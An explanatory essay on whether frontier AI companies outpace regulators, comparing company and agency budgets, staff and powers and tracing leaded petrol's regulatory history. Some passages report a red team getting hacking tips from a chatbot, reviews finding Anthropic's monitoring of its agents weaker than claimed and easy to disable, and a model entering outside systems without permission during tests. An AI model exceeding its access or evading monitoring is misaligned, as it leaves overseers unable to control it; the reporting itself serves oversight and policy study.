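# Will large AI companies develop dangerous AI faster than regulators can respond?

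## The question and how to test it

Many people who follow artificial intelligence believe that a few large companies will build dangerous AI faster than governments can respond. They mean firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These firms train general-purpose models, which are programs that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. "Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable of these models at a given time and the companies that build them.

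The belief contains three claims: that companies will build dangerous AI, that regulators will respond late, and that money explains the gap. Any one of these could be wrong even if the other two are right. Money may not explain the gap, though that claim is the easiest to take for granted because the companies have far larger budgets than the agencies. Parliaments were slow before any AI company existed, and an agency with a small budget can delay a rich company for years if the law forbids sales without the agency's approval.

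Testing the belief requires a narrow definition of "dangerous". A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, mainly through cyberattacks, biological weapons or acting outside human control. Testers look for such capabilities with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A model can have a dangerous capability for months without anyone being harmed. For example, a company that trains a model able to break into hospital networks has built dangerous AI in this sense, even if its safeguards stop every customer who tries to use it that way. The claim that companies will build dangerous AI is therefore weaker than it sounds, and most of the dispute is about whether regulators will be late and why.

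Responding to a danger involves three separate tasks: learning of it, making a binding rule against it, and enforcing the rule. A voluntary commitment, which is a company's promise to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it, may change what the company does, but it is not a binding rule. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. In Liu's account, a government's lag ends with a new enforceable obligation, a formal review or the delivery of material support, but not with public statements or preliminary consultations. For frontier AI, a binding rule is a better marker of a response than a formal review, because a review still leaves a company free to carry on as before.

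### Who would have to respond

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, fine a company and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. On paper, these powers are the widest of any of the Western bodies.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside a government department. Its staff evaluate models, often before release and with the companies' cooperation. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

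The American counterpart is a testing centre in the Commerce Department, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 it had no statute of its own, but a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director left in July after three months in the job, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

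California matters because several of the leading companies are based there. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

### Why law falls behind

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this problem. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor, traces the problem to two causes.

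One cause is that legislators write statutes as if technology and science would not change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for areas with dirty air based on how far each exceeded the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the limit, so the penalty scale no longer made sense, and litigation followed.

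The other cause is that legal institutions have slowed down. American agencies must do more and more analysis before they issue a rule, partly to satisfy Congress and partly to survive a challenge in court. Legislatures rarely return to a subject, and often do so only after a disaster. The resulting rules can be too strict as easily as too lax. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Researchers soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

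Marchant gives numbers for the speed of technology, such as the cost of DNA sequencing falling about 100,000-fold in a decade, but the evidence for the slowness of law is mostly anecdotes and quotations from experts who feel that law is falling behind. Scholars still dispute how much rulemaking has slowed. Even if technology is fast and legislatures are slow, showing that a rule came too late requires measuring the time between a particular danger and the rule against it.

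In the introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland argues against the view that law should mostly leave a technology alone until it nears practical use. He gives two reasons. Officials who start early learn about the technology alongside the engineers. Technologies also get "locked in" as other systems come to depend on them, until change is difficult or impossible.

### When waiting is reasonable

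Askland's worry about lock-in is half of an older argument, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar of technology David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later, when everyone could see the harms, whole economies were organized around the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason why control becomes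 harder, which is that by then there are groups with an interest in keeping the technology.

The early half of the dilemma makes some delay rational. Suppose a gas heater is worth $20 million to society if it is safe, but has a one in ten chance of leaking carbon monoxide. Banning it at once means a 90% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $18 million. Suppose also that a year on the market would show whether it leaks, and that if it does, the injuries and recall would cost $30 million. Waiting then has an expected loss of $3 million, so a sensible regulator waits. If the injuries and recall would cost $300 million, the expected loss from waiting is $30 million and a ban is better. The two options break even at $180 million. Not knowing the risks therefore justifies delay only while the damage done in the meantime stays limited, and people worry that the damage from biological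 weapons or loss of control over AI might not be limited.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list related advice, such as keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly on the last point because a handful of companies build it in vast data centres. How easily mistakes can be corrected depends on how a model is released. If it runs on a company's own servers, the company can switch it off in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download.

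Croy makes a good objection. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody has. Croy replies that the ignorance is never that complete. Some consequences of most technologies can be foreseen, and those of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. The same is true of frontier AI. Evaluations give some warning of what a model can do, though much less of what people will do with it. A regulator who pleads ignorance therefore has a case, but it gets weaker each time an evaluation finds a dangerous capability.

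### Four dates

We can measure lateness using four dates for each danger: when the danger began, when an authority learned of it, when a binding rule took effect, and when an authority first enforced that rule. The response lag is the time from the first date to any later one. Suppose the invented heater did leak, with the following history.

| Date | What happened | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | The leaking heater goes on sale | – |
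| January 2012 | Doctors warn the safety authority | 2 years |
| July 2015 | A rule requiring a shut-off valve takes effect | 5 years 6 months |
| January 2017 | The authority fines a maker for the first time | 7 years |

An official could truthfully say that the authority had a rule in force three and a half years after the warning, and a victim that nobody paid a penalty for seven years. If the maker redesigned the heater every January, the rule took effect after five redesigns and may have required a valve that no longer fitted.

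Splitting the lag into stages also helps test the claim about money, because money would affect each stage differently. A company that hides its test results lengthens the time before an authority knows. Lobbying delays a rule or weakens it, and economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. An agency with too few investigators takes longer to enforce the rule. Ordinary procedure also causes delay at every stage, so a long lag alone does not prove that money caused it. Showing that requires direct evidence, such as lobbying records, or a comparison with an agency that was just as poorly funded and still acted in time.

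The dates can be hard to establish. The danger may begin when a company uses a model internally, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, and outsiders may learn the date much later or not at all. Liu warns that a government can respond quickly to the cases it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of them. Some dangers have no enforcement date yet, so their lag is still growing. If a rule was already in force when the danger appeared, the lag to a binding rule is zero or negative.

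### Whether the lag matters

Regulators could be years behind AI companies and still act before the consequences arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most serious case for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations have to change before AI changes much else, and that this sets the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Two of the three had laid the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

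On this view, a race between companies and regulators is the wrong picture. Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both mistakenly assume that the power of the models decides everything, which leads the critics to see slowing their development as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever regulators do, so they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They call resilience the most neglected defence today.

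A review published a few weeks earlier, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), points the other way, at least on capabilities. It scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026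 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. A legislator who relied on the best expert advice available in 2024 would have planned for this decades too late.

Todd disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Todd grants that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected, and this is what the argument about organisations predicts. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with a checkable answer, which make up most of Todd's benchmarks. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When AI agents wrote research papers for one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

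The test for a dangerous capability is which side of that gap it falls on, and whether any organisation must change before it can be used. Cyberattack is worrying on both counts. An intruder either gets into a network or does not, so the task is easy to check and easy to train for. A criminal gang needs only access to a model, while a hospital must retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before AI improves its diagnoses. Resilience is a sensible answer, since a hospital with well-maintained software and good backups has less to fear. But hospitals would have to build it at their usual pace of change, which is slow by Kapoor and colleagues' own account.

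## What the companies and the regulators have to spend

Outsiders got their first detailed look at Anthropic's finances in October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was almost four times as much as in the same period of 2025. By comparison, the US government's testing centre for frontier models gets about $10 million a year.

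### Money

Anthropic's costs are still growing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay about 70% of that, $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Other readers of the prospectus give different totals. Forlini's figure is in the title of *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

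Some of this computing runs existing models for customers and has little to do with building new ones. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculated from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% or $6.5 billion, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

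The figures for OpenAI come from documents that reached reporters. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on its audited accounts. Its revenue was $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development, nearly four times its gross profit, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI told investors in February that its long-run computing bill would be around $600 billion, but by July its estimate was $856 billion, as Stan reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

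Google's spending on frontier AI is harder to isolate because the company also sells advertising and cloud services. Its parent, Alphabet, had a free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). Although Alphabet is one of the most profitable companies in the world, it spent more cash that quarter than its business brought in.

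The UK's AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, about $88 million. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) gives a figure of $10 million for the American centre. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) gives the same figure and compares it with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The American numbers come from the press and from an advocate of stricter rules, so they are best treated as round figures.

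Anthropic spent a little over $61 million a day on computing in the second quarter, and OpenAI spent about $96 million a day on research and development in the first quarter. At those rates, each company would take the following times to spend an amount equal to each public budget.

| Public budget for one year | Anthropic's computing | OpenAI's research and development |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre, about $10 million | 4 hours | 2½ hours |
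| UK AI Security Institute, about $88 million | 34 hours | 22 hours |
| FDA drug oversight, $2.1 billion | 34 days | 22 days |

No government testing body could build a rival model to find out what the frontier ones can do. But the table does not show that these bodies have too little money to regulate, since most of the companies' money buys things a regulator doesn't need, just as a building inspector doesn't need a construction firm's budget. The FDA oversees thousands of medicines while the American testing centre deals with a handful of companies, so the FDA's 210-to-1 advantage over the centre is a less direct comparison, although it looks more damning because both are public bodies.

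Comparing what each side spends on safety may be fairer. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work. If all of the $6.5 billion had gone to research, the safety share would be about $390 million in six months, nearly nine times the UK institute's entire budget for the same period. The true figure is probably lower, because the $6.5 billion also covers free users and routine internal use. The 6% is also uncertain, because it is based on rough labels for a single week.

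### Staff

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The UK institute has a little over 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. That gives Anthropic around 50 employees for each technical expert at the UK institute and more than 130 for each member of the Commission's unit. Many of Anthropic's employees sell products or keep them running, so these ratios overstate the gap in expertise. But the Commission's unit also has to deal with every other company that offers a frontier model in Europe.

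The gap in pay is probably harder to close. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's share sale left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each. That much money could fund the American centre for ten years.

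Some people take the pay cut anyway, and several call it a government "tour of duty". The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. An agency that hires from the industry gets people who know how the models work, but they also have friends in the industry and perhaps a job to go back to. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and were discussing $900 billion by May 2026, and few governments could expect every recruit to make a sacrifice like that.

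### What a good test costs

Testing a model costs far less than training one. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even at the top of the UK institute's ordinary pay scale, the salaries would come to about $100,000, which Anthropic spends on computing every two and a half minutes.

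Finding holes in a model's safeguards can also require few resources. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's red team, whose members simulate attacks on AI systems, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has about 100 employees and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

However, a cheap test can give the wrong answer. In July 2026 the institute warned against interpreting a model's score on a cyber test without knowing how much computing the tester paid for. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests may underestimate a model and then make bad decisions about its release. The institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

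In a hacking test, a model that has found no way into a network after an hour may find one after a day, but the longer run costs more. A tester who stops after an hour records a failure, but a foreign intelligence service would keep going, so the test measures only what an attacker with little money could do.

Good tests will therefore probably become more expensive as models get better at long tasks. Suppose a thorough set of tests needs $1 million of computing per model, and an agency has to test 20 models a year. The $20 million bill would be trivial for any of the companies. It would be less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget, but twice the American centre's. A budget that small does stop an agency from learning what it needs to know.

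But the agency does not have to cover the whole cost itself. The UK institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly owned computing. Drug companies pay for their own clinical trials, and the FDA checks the results. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study of its research, and METR took no other payment. The weakness of that last arrangement is that the company being examined decides how much testing to support.

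### Political spending

Companies can also spend money to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That would fund the American testing centre for a decade. The group's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic took the other side, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

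Campaign money has not kept AI regulation off the agenda. Kornbluh reads the November 2026 election as a demand for government to step in, and lists proposals that members of both houses of Congress have made since, including mandatory reporting of safety incidents and independent checks before release. None of them is law. Campaign money could still matter a great deal at this stage, because a company that opposes any new rule only needs the bill to stall. Spending totals cannot show whether the money has had an effect. A clause dropped from a bill after a company objected to it would be better evidence.

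### What outsiders can see

Even an agency with plenty of money and staff could be badly informed. Anthropic wrote a public version of its August 2026 risk report and a fuller internal one. In one section it argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their makers did not intend. Three METR researchers read the internal version and assessed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

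Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who studied the whole public report would have overrated the monitoring, and a larger research budget would not have helped.

Some of the secrecy had a respectable reason. Anthropic admitted publicly that its monitoring did not cover all of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable it. It kept the details private so that they would not turn up in search results or in the data that future models learn from. That is a good argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator, who could read them under a duty of confidentiality.

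METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the same problem on a larger scale. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check whether METR's conclusions are right.

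The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

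Some of the missing information does not exist in usable form. Gan notes that Anthropic runs, plans and assesses its computing as a single pool instead of task by task, so its estimate of the share going to safety depended on one week of rough labels. An inspector with full legal powers could demand a proper breakdown and find that nobody had kept one. The remedy would be a rule requiring companies to keep these records, and it would have to take effect before regulators need them.

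Access has improved since these reviews began. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over what they published about risk, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic block their review altogether, though it made no redactions.

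A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that no such arrangement could work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them, and that some of them have close social ties to company staff, of a kind that would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

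The last objection is the most serious. More staff and stricter conflict rules would deal with the other two, but they would not stop a company from sending evaluators home when it dislikes what they find, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. In METR's defence, it has published conclusions that embarrassed its host. In May it also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected it to revise the public version. Outsiders with no legal power can evidently get a company to correct a document, but this does not show that they could get it to hold back a model.

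### Access and authority

Among the bodies that deal with frontier AI, the better-funded are not the more powerful, which suggests that a lack of money is not the main cause of delay.

| Body | Resources | What it can examine | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | About $10 million a year | Models that companies volunteer | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $88 million a year | Models before release, if companies agree | No |
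| European Commission | About 40 people in its AI safety unit | Documents and models, on demand | It can order a model off the EU market |
| METR | Six people inside Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk team can | No |

The UK institute has nearly nine times the American centre's money and has used it well, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill, and its researchers get no information about how companies train their models. The Commission can demand documents and METR can read them at the companies, and neither advantage came from a large budget. Similarly, in the early 1960s a single FDA reviewer could keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market because the law let the agency refuse an application until the maker supplied better evidence.

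The prospectus is an example of what legal authority can do. Anthropic could not sell any shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission took effect, so it produced several hundred pages on its finances and risks. It disclosed incidents in which its model had got into outside systems without permission during security tests, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. The commission got this information without matching Anthropic's spending or sending anyone to work in its offices. It is a large agency with expert staff, though, so this does not prove that a poorer one would have done as well.

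An agency still needs enough money to use its powers. Ten million dollars would pay about 50 experts at $195,000 each and leave nothing for computing, so the American centre would struggle to test every frontier model thoroughly even if Congress made testing compulsory. The Commission has wide powers but only 40 people to use them. If they order a company to withdraw a model, they will have to defend the order in court against lawyers the company can easily afford.

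The large companies also have more to lose from a delay. Anthropic owes $441 billion for computing that it cannot cancel, and it needs revenue from new models to pay for it. A delay of a few months, which would be an inconvenience to a smaller firm, could put Anthropic in serious difficulty. The more a company has committed in advance, the more it is worth spending to keep regulators from gaining the power to delay a release.

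Most of Kornbluh's proposed remedies concern powers and duties, such as making companies prove that a model is safe and setting deadlines for the agencies that write the standards. Only one, a separate source of income for a new regulator, concerns funding. Putting powers before funding seems right. Congress could multiply the testing centre's budget by ten for less than Anthropic spends on computing in two days, but the centre would then resemble the UK institute, with better tests and still no power to stop a release.

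## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In the 1920s the US Public Health Service had no power to stop the sale of leaded petrol, a dangerous fuel, and relied on the fuel's makers for most of what it knew about it. Leaded petrol contains tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops an engine from "knocking", or burning its fuel unevenly. Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered this effect on 9 December 1921. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1 February 1923, less than fourteen months later. The last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

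### Fourteen months to market

Lead was a known poison. The Roman engineer Vitruvius had described what its fumes did to the body, and the American doctor Alice Hamilton had become known for finding more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois. But a penny's worth of lead was enough to treat a gallon of petrol, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led GM's fuel research, expected profits of about $36 million a year. GM and its part-owner DuPont sold the fuel as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead, and in 1924 they formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey.

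The companies later told the public that nothing else would work. Kovarik shows from their memos that they privately discussed several alternatives, including benzene and ordinary alcohol. Petrol with 10 to 20% alcohol worked just as well. Ford reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon, so the alcohol in a gallon of the blend would have cost one to four cents and replaced some of the petrol. GM's researchers thought they could make more money with lead.

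In October 1922, before leaded petrol first went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, used archival records to trace the response to his letter. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was any risk. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to DuPont instead. Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data.

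The director was proposing to sell leaded petrol first and see whether it harmed people. That would work only if someone noticed the harm, and lead can build up in people for years before they look ill.

### The deaths of 1924

GM expected people to distrust a study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. At first the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. From June 1924 it had to show GM its manuscripts for comment, and that August the Ethyl Corporation asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau staff kept the word "lead" out of their letters in case a newspaper saw them. Under its older terms with METR, Anthropic had a similar power to block a review but did not use it.

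Meanwhile, workers making tetraethyl lead were breathing it in. In late October 1924, at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, five of the 49 workers died within days and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. Men had already died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers called the Deepwater plant "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them snatched at insects that weren't there. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths at the three plants, while Kovarik's figures total at least 19.

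Local authorities responded quickly. New Jersey shut the Bayway plant in early November, and New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. New York City's ban lasted more than three years.

The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth man died, and reported that lead was unlikely to build up in the streets. Critics noted that the Bureau's staff had kept the test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not collect. Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist and consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, then vouched for the fuel's "complete safety" in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*.

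### The conference and the seven-month study

In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming called industry, unions and doctors to a conference in Washington. He opened by telling them that no federal law gave his service authority over the sale of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. Frank Howard, representing Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that the poisoning would come on so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He wanted the makers to prove the additive harmless first.

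Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired the year before, made the argument that prevailed. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public, but said they would not give up so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". The principle that a product stays on sale until its critics prove that it does harm became known as the Kehoe rule.

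The conference asked for a committee of independent experts, paid from public funds, to report by January if possible. The committee's study covered 252 men: 134 who drove vehicles that ran on leaded petrol or handled it at work, 57 who did the same jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 who worked in factories full of lead dust. It included no children, and nobody could have used the fuel for as long as three years.

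The committee also needed to know how much lead ordinary people would breathe in. One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, estimated this from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. His very tentative figure was 0.02 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per cubic metre of air. By the 1960s city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, more than fifty times his estimate.

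In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" at present for a ban. It also warned that conditions might be very different once the fuel was widely used, and that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease. The members urged Congress to pay for more research, but Congress never did. The Public Health Service left the research to the industry, as Kehoe advised, and sales resumed in June 1926.

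### How the Kehoe rule caused delay

Most public health experts in 1925 accepted something like the Kehoe rule. They expected oil to run short, and thought it unfair to ban a fuel that saved oil unless there was definite proof that it was harmful. But *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on the work of the historian Alan Loeb, who points out that Ethyl gained either way. If lead was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if not, Ethyl could keep selling it for the many years that proof would take.

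Proof required research, and for about four decades the industry paid for nearly all of it. Lead companies built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), companies could stop scientists they funded from publishing, and almost all the relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry.

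Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. His comparison groups were workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead and Mexican villagers who ate from dishes that contained lead, and both groups had taken in extra lead. Some of his error was honest, since the air and chemicals in most laboratories of the time also contained lead.

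Kehoe also argued that lead did no harm below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. US health officials now recommend action when a child's blood has 3.5. Doctors who used Kehoe's threshold found few cases of poisoning outside factories, and the industry could cite the lack of cases as evidence that its fuel was safe. To test that claim, an outsider would have needed a laboratory, years of funding and a cleaner way to measure lead.

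### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had all three, though he had acquired them to measure the age of the Earth. His rock samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and his own hair, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. There he could measure lead in things that modern industry had barely contaminated, such as deep-sea tuna, old Greenland ice and mummies from before the Iron Age. In 1965 he estimated that the typical amount of lead in Americans, which Kehoe had called normal, was about 100 times the natural amount.

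Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended printing it so that others could see how wrong it was. Citing a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, Needleman reports that Ethyl's representatives offered Patterson research money for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate committee in June 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence of danger and that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. The chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked Patterson whether it was logical to separate natural levels of lead from typical ones, and Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

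Patterson had shown that industry had contaminated nearly everyone with lead, which ended Kehoe's monopoly on the evidence. But Kehoe demanded proof that the contamination was making people ill, and Patterson had not provided it. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels of lead. Scientists from DuPont and Ethyl had helped write its report, and the academy had left Patterson off the panel.

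### The phase-down

By then, the Clean Air Act of 1970 had given the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate fuel additives to protect health. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the EPA's first limits on lead, were both in their first full-time jobs. They recall that the agency read the act as allowing it to take precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm, a reading that reversed the Kehoe rule.

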